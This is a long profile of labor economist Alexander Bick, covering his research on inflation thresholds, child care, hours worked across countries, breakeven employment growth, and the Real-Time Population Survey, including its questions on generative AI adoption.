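# Alexander Bick: the career and research of a labor economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis

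## Education, university posts and the move to the St. Louis Fed

Alexander Bick, born in 1981, is a German macroeconomist and labor economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, one of the twelve regional banks of the US central bank. He studies how much people work, and for years he did this by comparing working hours across countries. In 2020 he and the economist Adam Blandin started the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. Since 2024 they have used it to ask people about generative AI, such as ChatGPT, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts.

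People outside economics come across Bick's name mainly because of the AI figures. Blandin's *Working Papers* page lists those who have used or covered the paper behind these figures, including Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, the Congressional Budget Office, the International Energy Agency and most of the large American newspapers.

### Frankfurt: inflation and child care

Bick studied at Goethe University in Frankfurt, his home city. He received his Diplom, a German degree roughly equal to a master's, in 2006 and his doctorate in 2009. In his thesis, *Essays in Empirical Macroeconomics*, he thanks his supervisors, Dieter Nautz and Dirk Krueger, and the University of Pennsylvania, which he visited with German academic exchange funding. He then stayed at Goethe University as an assistant professor until 2012.

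Two of the thesis's three chapters are about inflation, and the first asks at what rate inflation starts to go along with slower growth. An ordinary regression handles this badly, because it fits a single slope: an extra point of inflation has to cost the same growth whether prices are rising by 3% a year or by 30%. A threshold model allows two slopes. In simplified form, with π for inflation and γ for the threshold:

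- growth = country effect + δ + β₁π + other factors, if π is at or below γ
- growth = country effect + β₂π + other factors, if π is above γ

The economist estimates γ by trying many values and keeping the one that fits the data best. Bick added δ to the standard version of the model, which came from the econometrician Bruce Hansen. This term lets the baseline level of growth, as well as the slope, differ between the two regimes. If the baseline does differ, leaving out δ biases the estimated slopes and threshold, and Bick found this bias large enough to matter for developing countries. He and Nautz then applied the same model to US cities to study how inflation affects the variation among individual price changes, and settled on two thresholds.

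The best-known paper in this line came later, with Nautz and Stephanie Kremer. *Inflation and Growth* (2013) extends the threshold model to cases where growth affects the explanatory variables, such as a country's past income. Using data from 124 countries, they estimated the threshold at about 2% inflation for industrialized economies and about 17% for the rest. In the second group, they found no significant link between inflation and growth below 17%, but this result is an association and only weak evidence that inflation below that level is harmless. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists 397 citations for the paper on its page *Details about Alexander Bick*, more than for anything else he has published.

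The third chapter foreshadowed the rest of his career. West Germany had little subsidized child care for the youngest children, and few mothers of children under three had jobs. Bick studied whether the first fact explained the second. In the published version, *The quantitative role of child care for female labor force participation* (Bick, 2016), he used a life-cycle model to simulate women's decisions over the years about whether to have children, whether to work part-time or full-time, and what child care to use. He chose the model's preference parameters so that the simulated choices matched German survey data, then changed the policy and reran the simulation.

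In the model, more mothers work when there are more subsidized child care places, but the increase is too small for the shortage of places to explain the low employment of mothers with children under three. The larger response is in hours, as many mothers who work part-time would switch to full-time. The birth rate does not rise, although raising it was one of the stated aims of such reforms, as Bick notes in *The Quantitative Role of Child Care for Female Labor Force Participation*. These results depend on how well the model describes families' decisions. Bick gave it one hard test in the thesis by running it for East Germany and comparing the output with what East German women actually did.

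### Arizona State, labor supply and the co-authors

In 2012 Bick moved to Arizona State University as an assistant professor. He received tenure in 2018 and taught in the MBA and PhD programs. Most of his work there was on labor supply, which is how much people choose to work, counting both whether they work at all and for how many hours. The two parts multiply:

hours per adult = (workers ÷ adults) × (hours worked ÷ workers)

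If 75% of adults have a job and the average worker puts in 36 hours a week, the country averages 27 weekly hours of work per adult. The average would be the same if 90% of adults worked 30 hours each. Economists call the share of adults who work the extensive margin and the hours per worker the intensive margin. Central banks mostly watch the extensive margin, through the unemployment and employment rates. Bick, Blandin and Fuchs-Schündeln made this point in *Reassessing Economic Constraints* at the 2022 Jackson Hole symposium, the yearly central bankers' meeting in Wyoming. The child care result shows why the distinction matters, because a count of workers would miss most of the effect.

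Bick has written nearly all of this work with others. Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln is a macroeconomist at Goethe University in Frankfurt, where Bick worked until 2012, so their collaboration may have begun there. Their first joint discussion paper, on taxes and the working hours of married couples, dates from 2012. David Lagakos, who studies developing economies, joined them to compare hours worked in rich and poor countries.

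Blandin earned his doctorate at Arizona State while Bick was on the faculty. He has since taught at Virginia Commonwealth University and Vanderbilt, and he is now Bick's most frequent co-author. Richard Rogerson of Princeton, a senior figure in the study of labor supply, wrote with both of them on how pay varies with hours worked. Karel Mertens, an economist at the Dallas Fed, worked with them on research about working from home. He presumably joined them because the Dallas Fed was a partner in the pandemic survey. David Deming, a labor economist at Harvard, wrote the AI adoption paper with Bick and Blandin.

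Much of this research circulated long before a journal published it. Economists post drafts as working papers, often in several series at once, and readers cite them straight away. *Hours and Wages*, by Bick, Blandin and Rogerson, is typical. According to its 2022 draft, the first draft dates from November 2018. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private network of American economists, issued it as a working paper in 2020, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in August 2022, nearly four years after the first draft. A working paper's numbers can change before publication, and journal referees may not have reviewed them yet. Fed speeches cited the AI adoption paper while it was still a working paper. By its October 2025 draft, the three authors had revised and resubmitted it to the journal *Management Science*.

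### The move to the Fed, and two conflicting dates

Bick joined the St. Louis Fed in June 2022. He was an economic policy advisor in July 2024. By April 2025 he was a senior economic policy advisor, and he still held that title in March 2026.

Published accounts of Bick's career differ on where he spent the fall of 2019. The CV from the St. Louis Fed (2025) lists him as a research economist at St. Louis that term. The previous year's version, from the St. Louis Fed (2024), places him at the Minneapolis Fed, as do the biographies from the University of Central Florida (UCF) and Equitable Growth, a Washington research funder, both of which call it a sabbatical. The Minneapolis Fed also has a page for him, with a publication list that stops in 2019. He was almost certainly at the Minneapolis Fed, and the 2025 CV entry looks like a mistake.

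The sources also disagree about when he left Arizona State. Both CVs give 2023, a year after he started at the Fed, while UCF gives 2022. The CVs are probably correct. Bick and his colleagues listed both the St. Louis Fed and Arizona State under his name on the handout for their Jackson Hole talk in August 2022, so he seems to have held both posts for a time. A leave of absence would explain that, though neither CV mentions one.

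### What a Reserve Bank economist does: the breakeven notes

The regional Reserve Banks supervise local banks, handle payments and do economic research. An economist like Bick divides his time between academic papers, much as he would at a university, and short notes on current questions for policymakers and reporters. A manager in the St. Louis research division says the readers of its bank publications include central bank governors, international journalists and students.

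The notes carry a disclaimer that the views in them are not necessarily those of the bank or the Federal Reserve System. Bick's colleague Vandenbroucke has a similar one on his personal website. The disclaimers are probably there because investors search anything with the Fed's name on it for hints about what the committee that sets US interest rates will do next. They let an economist publish an estimate without implying that the committee endorses it.

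Bick has written notes on breakeven employment growth, the number of new jobs needed each month to keep the unemployment rate unchanged. It helps in judging whether the government's monthly jobs figure is good. In a simple example from the San Francisco Fed (2024), if 100,000 people join the labor force each month and unemployment is 4%, the economy needs 96,000 new jobs a month.

In the St. Louis Fed's *Breakeven Employment Growth* (2025), Bick and his colleague Victoria Gregory calculated the breakeven figure for February 2025. They took the CBO's projection that the population aged 16 and over would grow by about 260,000 a month and multiplied that number by the share of people working or looking for work (62.6%) and by the share of those who have a job when unemployment is 4.1% (95.9%).

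Both percentages come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly government survey of households used to calculate the official unemployment rate. The headline jobs number comes from a separate survey of employers, which finds slightly fewer jobs, so they also multiplied by 0.979 to get about 153,000 jobs a month.

In February the economy added an initially estimated 151,000 jobs, later revised to 117,000, and unemployment edged up, roughly as the formula implies. In March unemployment rose again even though the economy added 228,000 jobs, far above breakeven. Bick and Gregory thought the most likely explanation was that the population had grown faster than projected. That explanation looks weaker now, since the CBO later cut its estimate of net immigration for 2025 from 175,000 people a month to 34,000. A change of a tenth of a point in a sample survey can also be noise.

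The cut in the immigration figures did much more damage to the 153,000 itself. The formula barely responds to the unemployment target: aiming for 3.5% instead of 4.2% adds only about 1,000 jobs. Population growth is what moves it, and immigration is the part of population growth that is hardest to forecast. By August, Bick (2025), in *Lower Immigration Projections Mean Lower Breakeven Employment Growth Estimates*, had brought the estimate down to between 32,000 and 82,000. In March 2026 he widened the range to between 15,000 and 87,000, in the St. Louis Fed's *Breakeven Employment Growth* (2026), using three projections for the year:

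| Projection for 2026 | Net immigration per month | Breakeven jobs per month |
|---|---|---|
| American Enterprise Institute and Brookings, low | −77,000 | 15,000 |
| American Enterprise Institute and Brookings, high | 15,000 | 68,000 |
| CBO | 48,000 | 87,000 |

Multiplying the formula's other terms together shows that each additional 1,000 immigrants a month raises the breakeven rate by a little under 600 jobs. So nearly all the uncertainty in Bick's range comes from immigration.

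He leaned toward the low end. Payrolls grew by an average of only 17,000 a month in January and February 2026, yet unemployment in February was the same as in December. He also used employment growth in 2025 to estimate immigration that year, and got a net outflow of about 67,000 people a month. He warned that this could overstate the outflow if some immigrants had left formal jobs but stayed in the country.

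Other Fed economists have produced similar or lower estimates. In October 2025, the Kansas City Fed estimated 77,000 jobs a month for 2026, or 29,000 with no net immigration. By April 2026, Federal Reserve Board economists Seth Murray and Ivan Vidangos had estimated a rate near zero, according to Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026). If they are right, a month of job losses is almost as likely as a month of gains even in a healthy economy.

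The Chicago Fed warns that these numbers can mislead when they are first released. In 2022–24 the working-age population grew faster than estimated at the time, so the breakeven rate was higher than it seemed and the job market looked stronger than it was. In 2026 Bick worries about the opposite error. If immigration is lower than anyone has projected, job growth that looks weak may be all the economy needs.

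## How much people work in rich and poor countries

To compare hours per adult over whole years, Bick and his co-authors split hours per worker into the number of weeks people work and the hours they put in during each of those weeks:

annual hours per adult = employment rate × weeks worked per year × hours per working week

Bick, Brüggemann and Fuchs-Schündeln (2016) report in *Hours Worked in Europe and the US* that Americans have about 3.5 weeks of vacation and public holidays a year, and Europeans about 6.8. In a hypothetical country where 70% of adults have a job and a normal working week is 40 hours, American time off would leave 48.5 working weeks and an average of 0.70 × 48.5 × 40 = 1,358 hours per adult a year. European time off would leave 45.2 working weeks and an average of 0.70 × 45.2 × 40 = 1,266 hours, nearly 7% less, with the same people in the same jobs on the same weekly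 schedule.

### Why the official figures are hard to compare

Labor force surveys ask people how much they worked in one particular week, and the choice of week can greatly affect the results. The CPS always asks about the week containing the 12th of the month, so it misses the Fourth of July and Thanksgiving. Until 2002, the French survey covered only six weeks in late winter and early spring. By 2006 it ran all year. Using the year-round data, Bick and colleagues found that the old schedule would have overstated the average French working week by 3.1 hours.

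Surveying every week of the year does not solve the problem, because people underreport their time off. European respondents reported 3.3 weeks off a year, about half the true figure. German respondents left out 5.5 weeks. The German statistical office has some evidence that people just back from vacation are too busy to fill in the questionnaire, or feel it would be wrong to describe a week off when they normally work hard.

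Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Bettina Brüggemann, an economist at McMaster University in Canada, therefore took vacations out of the survey answers and put them back in from outside sources. They used a person's usual hours if that person had worked less because of a holiday. They then multiplied average weekly hours by the number of working weeks left after official holidays and typical annual leave. Using only the old survey weeks instead of the full year changed annual hours per worker by an average of 3.5% before the adjustment and 0.8% after it. The method gives every worker in a country the same holidays, but a version that let holidays vary between workers produced similar results.

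Most earlier research used hours from the national accounts, the official statistics behind GDP. Each country's statistical office estimates these hours differently (Germany's draws on more than 60 data sets), and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that collects the estimates, warns against using them to compare the level of hours between countries. For 2005 to 2007, Europeans worked 7% less than Americans according to the national accounts, but 19% less according to the labor force surveys.

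The official numbers also change after publication. In *Data Revisions of Aggregate Hours Worked* (2019), the gap for 2003 is 18% in the data that earlier researchers used and 11% in the 2016 releases of the same data. Bick and his co-authors prefer the surveys because they can apply one method everywhere, though they call it an open question which source is better for international comparisons. CPS hours agree well with those from time-use diaries, which gives the survey data some outside support for the United States.

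### Poor countries and rich countries

Data on poor countries were much worse. The Total Economy Database, a standard source, had 304 annual figures for countries that would count as low-income today. Its compilers had interpolated or extrapolated 89 of them. For another 154, Bick and his co-authors found either no original source or a source with no information on hours per worker.

Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos built a database of household surveys from 80 countries, mostly from around 2005, for *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (2017), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2018. Household surveys include the self-employed and unpaid family workers, who make up most of the workforce in poor countries. Bick and his coauthors counted all work that goes into GDP, including growing food for one's own family, but left out housework and child care at home. Their main results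 use 49 "core" countries, whose surveys ran throughout the year and asked about actual hours worked in all jobs during a recent week.

| Countries, by income | Employment rate | Weekly hours per worker | Weekly hours per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest third | 75.3% | 38.4 | 28.5 |
| Middle third | 52.7% | 41.1 | 21.7 |
| Richest third | 54.5% | 35.0 | 19.0 |

Adults in the poorest countries work 9.5 hours a week more than adults in the richest, or 50% more. American hours per adult fell by 4.7 a week over the twentieth century. About three quarters of the gap between the poorest and richest countries comes from differences in the share of adults who work, and one quarter from differences in hours per worker. A much smaller share of adults work in middle-income countries than in the poorest ones. Almost the same share work in the richest countries as in middle-income ones, but their workweeks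 are shorter.

Only 11 of the core countries are in the poorest third, and their average hours range from about 24 a week per adult in Malawi, Rwanda and Uganda to almost 40 in Cambodia. The average American, at 24.4 hours, works about as much as the average Malawian. When Bick and colleagues added 24 countries whose surveys cover only part of the year, the gap between poor and rich countries shrank from 9.5 hours to 7.3. It is still large, and it appears for both sexes and at every age and level of education. It is widest among people aged 55 and over, who work 21.8 hours a week in poor countries and 7.6 in rich ones. This suggests that public pensions play a part.

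The result for women is disputed. Benjamin Bridgman, Georg Duernecker and Berthold Herrendorf used time-use surveys from 43 countries and found, like Bick, that men's market hours fall as countries get richer, but that women's rise. Bick and his co-authors, who found that women in poor countries work 10 hours a week more than women in rich ones, replied that it was unclear how the other team had classified farm work and unpaid family workers. The classification could easily explain the disagreement, because many women in poor countries work unpaid on family farms, and counting some of that work as housework lowers their market hours. The two teams agree that people in rich countries do less housework, so housework has not simply replaced the lost market hours.

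Bick and his coauthors examined whether people in poor countries work long hours because they are individually poor or because of something about the country. Across the whole sample, workers with 10% higher wages worked about 1% fewer hours, and this barely changed when the comparison was limited to people within the same country. They concluded that low wages matter more than living in a poor country. I would put less weight on this conclusion than on the table.

 

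The wage here is earnings divided by hours, so anyone who overstates their hours also appears to earn a lower wage, which creates a false link between lower wages and longer hours. Bick and his coauthors tested for this in the five countries that had a second measure of hours. The measured relationship between wages and hours weakened in three, held in the United States and reversed in Peru. In the richest countries, including the United States, better-paid people already worked longer hours than worse-paid ones in the original data.

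Economists usually measure productivity as GDP per worker, which is 14.3 times higher in the richest third of countries than in the poorest third. Because people in poor countries work longer weeks, the gap in GDP per hour is larger, at 16.5 times.

The effect on living standards is larger. Bick and his co-authors calculated what fraction of rich-country consumption would leave someone who works rich-country hours as well off as the average person in a poor country. The fraction is 8.4% if only consumption counts and 5.3% if free time counts too, which raises the welfare gap from a factor of 12 to a factor of 19. They note that the calculation leaves out life expectancy and inequality. It also treats every hour without work as welcome leisure, which favors rich countries when people without work would rather have a job.

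### Why hours fall as countries grow richer

One explanation for shorter working hours in rich countries is the income effect, which means that people take more free time as they get richer. Another is that rich countries have higher taxes and larger welfare states, which weaken the incentive to work. In *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln, Lagakos and Hitoshi Tsujiyama put both into one model and found that income effects explained most of the difference in hours.

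A simple income effect doesn't easily explain why hours per worker in the table rise between the poorest and the middle group before they fall. *Structural change in labor supply and cross-country differences in hours worked* (2022), a later paper by Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and the same two colleagues, emphasizes the move from self-employment to wage work and the fixed costs of holding a wage job. A fixed cost, such as a commute, is the same however short the working day is. Someone can usefully work ten hours a week on a family plot, but a ten-hour wage job may not be worth the trip. As wage work replaces self-employment, some people therefore stop working and the rest work longer weeks, which matches the change between the first two rows of the table.

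In the 2021 working paper, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues estimated that this shift explains more than half of the fall in total hours at lower levels of development. In richer countries, falling fixed costs draw people back into employment. Income effects and growing welfare states imply that hours will keep falling, while a further fall in fixed costs would raise them. These conclusions come from a model fitted to differences between countries, and testing whether each country follows the same path would require long-run data on individual countries.

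### Europe and the United States

The best-known difference in hours worked among rich countries is between Europe and the United States. *Hours Worked in Europe and the United States* (Bick, Brüggemann and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2019) put the gap at 14% across 18 European countries. The 2016 draft of the paper put it at 19%, or 13.5% when countries were weighted by population, so the lower published figure may come from a change in weighting or from newer data.

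In the published version, Europe's extra weeks off account for a quarter to a half of the gap, and education accounts for another quarter to a half. Education matters because people with more schooling are more likely to have a job in every country, and Americans are more likely than Europeans to have degrees. People with jobs work similar weekly hours whatever their schooling.

The rest of the gap differs by region. Scandinavians and Western Europeans work shorter weeks than Americans, while in Eastern and Southern Europe fewer people have jobs. This breakdown does not establish causes. For example, sending more Italians to university would raise Italian employment only if the degrees themselves make people more employable.

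Economists have argued about the causes of this gap for two decades. In 2004 the Nobel laureate Edward Prescott attributed it to Europe's higher taxes, while Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote blamed unions and labor regulation. Using a model like Prescott's, Bick and his colleagues found that taxes explained more than 100% of the gap in the national accounts, but only 52% of the larger gap in the labor force surveys. Taxes may well matter, then, but the survey data leave room for other explanations. The large role of holidays gives some support to Alesina's side, since law and union contracts set much of Europe's vacation time. Bick and his colleagues also found that weeks worked are unrelated to a country's employment rate or weekly hours, which could mean that individuals do not choose their vacations freely.

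Europeans also appear more productive in the survey data, which show them working fewer hours than the national accounts indicate. Using the survey hours raises GDP per hour in Europe from 78% of the American level to 86%, and in Western Europe from 89% to 98%.

### How taxes treat married couples

Prescott's explanation has a further problem. A high tax rate should discourage both men and women from working, but among married people aged 25 to 54, how much men work in a country is almost unrelated to how much women work (the correlation is 0.06). In *Taxation and Labor Supply of Married Couples across Countries*, Bick and Fuchs-Schündeln (2017) found that differences in how countries tax couples explain much of this pattern. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper in 2018.

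Suppose a country taxes the first €20,000 of income at 10% and the rest at 30%. A husband earns €60,000, and his wife is considering a job that pays €20,000. Under separate taxation, each spouse pays tax on their own income. Under the German form of joint taxation, the tax office adds the two incomes, halves the sum, works out the tax on that half and doubles it.

| | Separate taxation | Joint taxation |
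|---|---|---|
| Couple's tax if she has no job | €14,000 | €10,000 |
| Couple's tax if she takes the job | €16,000 | €16,000 |
| Extra tax because she works | €2,000 | €6,000 |
| Tax on her first euro | 10 cents | 30 cents |

When both work, the couple pays the same tax under either system. Joint taxation lowers their tax by €4,000 while she stays home, but they lose that saving when she starts work. Her first euro is taxed at 30% because her husband's income already fills the lower bracket.

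Germany and Sweden show how much the tax treatment of couples can matter. A couple with one earner pays about a third of its income in tax in either country. But if the wife goes from no job to typical American hours, the couple's extra tax equals 49.6% of her earnings in Germany, which taxes couples jointly, and 28.0% in Sweden, which taxes them separately. Husbands in both countries work about 15% less than American husbands. Swedish wives work 4% less than American wives, and German wives work 34% less.

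To see how far this logic goes, Bick and Fuchs-Schündeln built a model in which each couple chooses its hours to maximize

ln(c) − αh₁³ − αh₂³ − q

Here c is the couple's consumption, h₁ and h₂ are the husband's and wife's hours, and α sets how much they dislike work. The cubes make each additional hour more burdensome than the last. The term q is a loss of utility that applies only if the wife works, and it varies from couple to couple, so some wives don't work. The authors chose α and the spread of q to fit American couples. They then kept these preferences fixed and put in the taxes, relative wages and education levels of 17 European countries.

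The model accounts for 58% of the gap between European and American husbands' hours and 88% of the gap for wives. According to the model, European wives work less mainly because of higher consumption taxes (48% of the gap on their own) and lower education (37%). Joint taxation does not help explain the gap, because the United States also taxes couples jointly, but differences in how countries tax couples help explain why wives' hours vary so much within Europe. Adding these differences to the model raises the correlation between predicted and actual hours from 0.28 to 0.43.

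The fit is still moderate, and some countries are far off. The model underestimates the hours of Danish wives by 335 a year and Portuguese wives by 270, and it overestimates those of French and Spanish husbands by 310. A more serious problem is that it gets wives' total hours roughly right only because two errors largely cancel out. It predicts that European wives are 7.5 percentage points less likely to have a job than American wives, when they are equally likely, and that those with jobs work 6% fewer hours, when the real difference is 17%. Bick and Fuchs-Schündeln suspect that the errors arise because the model leaves out part-time rights, since a legal right to shorter hours would bring more women into work and lower the average hours of those who have jobs.

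Other economists explain the same facts differently. Indraneel Chakraborty, Hans Holter and Serhiy Stepanchuk found that marriage and divorce rates help explain women's hours across countries and that taxes explain none of the variation. Their study included single people and a wider age range, and it approximated each tax system with a smooth curve, while Bick and Fuchs-Schündeln used the detailed tax rules. These differences make the two studies hard to compare directly. Rachel Ngai, Christopher Pissarides and Kelly Ragan credit Scandinavia's subsidized services, especially child care, for the long hours women work there despite high taxes.

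Child care probably matters, since the model underpredicts wives' employment most in countries that spend heavily on child care. But evidence that does not depend on this model also supports the tax effect. When Canada began taxing couples less jointly in 1988, the wives of high-earning men worked more.

### Pay, hours and the aims of central banks

The couples model assumes that a person who works half as many hours earns half as much. In *Hours and Wages* (2022), Bick, Blandin and Rogerson questioned that assumption using American data. Hours cluster heavily around 40 a week, and average hourly pay is highest for people who work about 50 hours.

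Part of this pattern could arise because different kinds of people choose different hours. Bick and his two coauthors used a model to separate that from the effect of hours on pay, and estimated that workers earn less per hour if they move above or below 40 hours a week. This would explain why so many people work 40 hours and hardly adjust when their circumstances change. It also makes it harder to infer how much people value free time from their responses to small wage changes. A worker who keeps the same schedule after a raise may have no well-paid alternative to a 40-hour week.

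US law requires the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment. In their Jackson Hole paper, Bick, Blandin and Fuchs-Schündeln asked whether the Fed should think about maximum hours instead. The two can diverge quickly. If 60% of adults have jobs and employers cut the working week from 40 hours to 38, the economy loses as much labor as if 3% of all adults had lost their jobs, but the unemployment rate does not change.

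However, a target for hours would be harder to set. Hours per worker also fall when people choose longer vacations or part-time work, and a central bank has no reason to prevent that. The bank would need to know both how many hours people work and how many they want to work, and know it soon enough to act.

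## The survey started in 2020 and its extension to generative AI

In late April 2020, the newest official figures on how many Americans had jobs covered the week of March 8 to 14, before the pandemic had done most of its economic damage. The next report, due on May 8, would cover the middle of April. CPS answers take about three weeks to process, so the monthly figures are always between three and eight weeks old. This delay hardly matters in normal times, but that spring it left policymakers "flying blind", as Bick and Blandin wrote in *Real-time labour market estimates during the 2020 coronavirus outbreak* (VoxEU, 2020).

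Blandin later said the project came from "a feeling of wanting to be involved in this big event", according to VCU News' *How a VCU economist’s project provided essential data early in the pandemic* (2021). He and Bick went from the idea to the first numbers in a few weeks. According to the wave list of the Real-Time Population Survey, they surveyed 1,118 people on April 8 and 9 about the week of March 29 to April 4. They published the results on April 15. The Dallas Fed became a partner in May and helped pay for the survey. The survey ran twice a month through September 2020 and then monthly until June 2021, and it has run two or three times a year since.

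### How the survey works

Bick and Blandin pay Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, to send invitations to online panels with about 15 million American members, who take surveys for money. They have no interviewers or list of addresses. In 2020 each completed survey cost them $5, of which the respondent received between $1.50 and $2.50. Qualtrics could usually collect 2,000 to 3,000 responses in two to four days.

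The low price is a large part of the appeal. In *Employer Reallocation During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Bick and Blandin (2022) calculated that a ten-minute survey of 1,500 people cost $7,500 this way. The same survey would have cost $39,500 through the Understanding America Study, a University of Southern California panel built on random sampling.

The cheaper panel is not a random sample, so Qualtrics applies quotas for sex, age, race and ethnicity, education, marital status, number of children, region and household income. In a survey of 2,000 people, it turns women away once about 1,000 have answered. Each quota covers only one trait, so a sample can have the right number of women and graduates but too few women with degrees.

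The questionnaire copies the CPS, word for word where practical, including the sequence of more than a dozen questions that determines whether people have a job, are looking for one or neither. This makes the results comparable with official figures while leaving room for questions the CPS does not ask. Respondents also answer for a spouse or partner who lives with them, which increases the number of people covered by about 60% at no extra cost.

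Bick and Blandin then weight the answers to match the CPS, using a method called raking. Suppose women are 60% of the sample but 50% of the population. Each woman then counts as 50/60 = 0.83 of a person and each man as 50/40 = 1.25. The next step makes the same correction for education. This slightly shifts the shares of men and women, so the algorithm repeats the corrections for all the traits until every share is close to its target.

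Small departures from the CPS wording had a large effect on the survey's results. In the first seven waves, the unweighted employment rate averaged ten percentage points below the official one. The CPS first asks whether people did any work for pay or profit last week. Bick and Blandin first asked whether people had a job, which they thought more natural online, and counted everyone who said no as not employed. This missed people who had worked but did not think of the work as a job. In July 2020 they ran both versions side by side. The CPS version raised the employment rate from 57.7% to 61.9%, which explained about two fifths of the gap.

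### How close the estimates came

The official figures for April were the first real test of the survey. On April 24, two weeks before the government's report, Bick and Blandin estimated that 55.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 had been employed in the week of April 12 to 18, down from 72.7% in March. The official figure was 62.7%, so they had correctly predicted an unprecedented fall in employment but overstated it by about seven percentage points.

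Some of the error was in the official figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics thought its interviewers had wrongly counted more than 7 million people as employed when the virus was keeping them from work. Bick, Blandin and Mertens (2020), in *Real-time survey to provide timelier labor market data in era of COVID-19*, corrected for this, which lowered the official employment rate to 59.0%. Their own estimate by then was 54.9%, still clearly too low. Their unemployment estimate was better. At 17.6%, it was above the official 14.2% but within the corrected range of 14.9% to 19.1%. Blandin called it "a good outcome as a first test" in VCU News' *New survey shows decline in employment has slowed since mid-April* (2020).

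By November the RPS figure for April had risen to 61.9%, less than a point from the official rate. In *The Labor Market Impact of a Pandemic*, Bick and Blandin (2020) had corrected the early waves for the question-order problem and changed the weights. These changes were sensible, but they were made after the official rate was known, so the 61.9% is weak evidence of how well the survey could forecast. The earlier 55.8% better reflects what a reader could have known in April.

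Bick and Blandin's data show that the RPS respondents, who came from paid online panels, differed from other Americans in ways that quotas did not capture. Even after the question-order correction and with weights for all the demographic traits, employment in the RPS was 5.7 points below the CPS. The respondents had been at least as likely as other Americans to have a job in February 2020 but had lost their jobs more often since then, perhaps because people who have just lost a job have more time for paid surveys.

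Bick and Blandin dealt with this by adding recent work history to the weights. They matched the shares of people who had been at work or on layoff at the time of the previous CPS, and the gap shrank to 0.5 points. They stress that the weights never use the current month's employment. But last month's employment is a very good predictor of this month's, so the close match on employment is a weak test. Better evidence comes from things the weights do not touch:

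| Measure | RPS | CPS |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weekly hours, February 2020 | 40.6 | 39.2 |
| Workers on hourly pay, February 2020 | 65.0% | 57.5% |
| Workers with 0–2 years at their employer before the pandemic | 32.9% | 36.7% |
| Workers with 10 or more years | 28.7% | 26.7% |
| Workers in health services, February 2020 | 10.7% | 13.9% |
| Workers in "other services", February 2020 | 12.7% | 4.9% |
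| February 2020 workers who had a job a year later | 89.7% | 88.8% |

Most of these are close. The large excess in "other services" probably comes from people who did not know which industry to pick. Average weekly earnings also match almost exactly, but only after Bick and Blandin dropped implausible or very high answers. In the RPS, 15.5% of workers reported earning more than $2,884.61 a week, compared with 1.1% in the CPS. This looks like careless answering, which weighting cannot fix. By 2024, Qualtrics was screening for it by removing people who rushed through the survey or would not promise to give their best answers.

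Unemployment is the weakest of the main measures. From May 2020 on, the RPS rate averaged 1.6 percentage points above the CPS rate, even with the final weights. One likely reason is that RPS respondents see a list of ways to look for work, while CPS respondents have to name them unprompted. The CPS rate may also be too low, because the survey interviews the same households up to eight times and they report higher unemployment in the first interview than later.

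### Job changes and working from home

The main finding from the pandemic survey concerns employer changes that the CPS could not measure at the time. CPS interviewers survey a household for four months, stop for eight, and then return for four more, but they do not ask whether people changed employers during the break. A supplement includes a question about how long people have been with their employer, but only every other January.

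Bick and Blandin asked workers when they had started with their current employer. Of those who had a job in February 2020, 26.2% were working for a different employer in March 2021, and another 11.0% had no job. In the CPS supplements from 1998 to 2020, the share with a new employer after a year never exceeded 13.1%. The share without a job was about the same as in the 2009 recession, so the pandemic stood out for how many people changed employers. Of workers with up to two years at their employer, 60.7% had left it, compared with 16.2% of those with ten years or more.

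This result is less secure than the employment figures because the CPS can confirm how many people still had a job a year later, but not how many had changed employers. Panel members had lost jobs unusually often, and people who lose jobs often end up with new employers. The weights correct for the extra job losses but may not fully correct for the extra employer changes that follow. The RPS also has no figure for an ordinary year, so the comparison is between its pandemic year and another survey's normal years. Given the size of the difference, job changes very likely rose, but it is less certain that they doubled.

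In 2021, Robert Kaplan, then president of the Dallas Fed, cited Bick and Blandin's research when he warned that the labor force might recover more slowly than people expected.

The survey also asked how often people commuted and worked from home, before the pandemic and in the previous week. Bick, Blandin and Mertens used the answers in *Work from Home Before and After the COVID-19 Outbreak*. They concluded that about three quarters of the increase in working from home came from new arrangements that would probably last. Their model predicted that Americans would work from home one day in five after the pandemic, up from one in seven before it.

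The home-working data are better supported than the job-change data because outside sources cover the same behavior. Commuting in the RPS rose and fell in line with cellphone location data. Bick, Blandin and two co-authors later found that the RPS's home-working rates also agree with those in four government surveys.

### Asking about generative AI

Bick and Blandin's survey could take new questions at short notice, and in 2024 they and Deming added a set on generative AI. In a Hoover Institution interview, Steven Davis introduced Deming as a researcher on skills, technology and the future of the labor market. Deming's interests fit an older line of research, in which economists used CPS questions about computers to study who gained from computerization.

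Deming said in the Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs* that he had read claims that AI was mostly hype and claims that it was the next big thing, and wanted to know which was true. He had leaned toward thinking it was mostly hype. In Michigan Public's *Americans are using AI at fairly high rates*, he said the high rate of use surprised him and made him more optimistic about AI's effect on the economy.

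The generative AI questions began with a pilot survey in June 2024, which received 2,551 responses. The full set followed in August, with 5,014 responses. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the questions to August, while the 2025 revision of the adoption paper dates it to June.

The AI section opens with a short definition and three examples: ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney. People who say they had not heard of generative AI before the survey skip the rest and count as non-users. Everyone else who has a job then gets this question:

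*Do you use Generative AI for your job?*

The question about using AI at work is based on one that first appeared in the CPS in October 1984: "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" The CPS dropped "directly" in 2001, and the AI question also omits it. A second question covers use outside the job. The CPS version said "at home", but people now use AI on their phones away from home, and many work from home.

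Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) reported in the first version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that 39.4% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024. Among workers, 28.0% used it for their job and 24.2% had done so in the previous week. About a third of all adults used it outside work.

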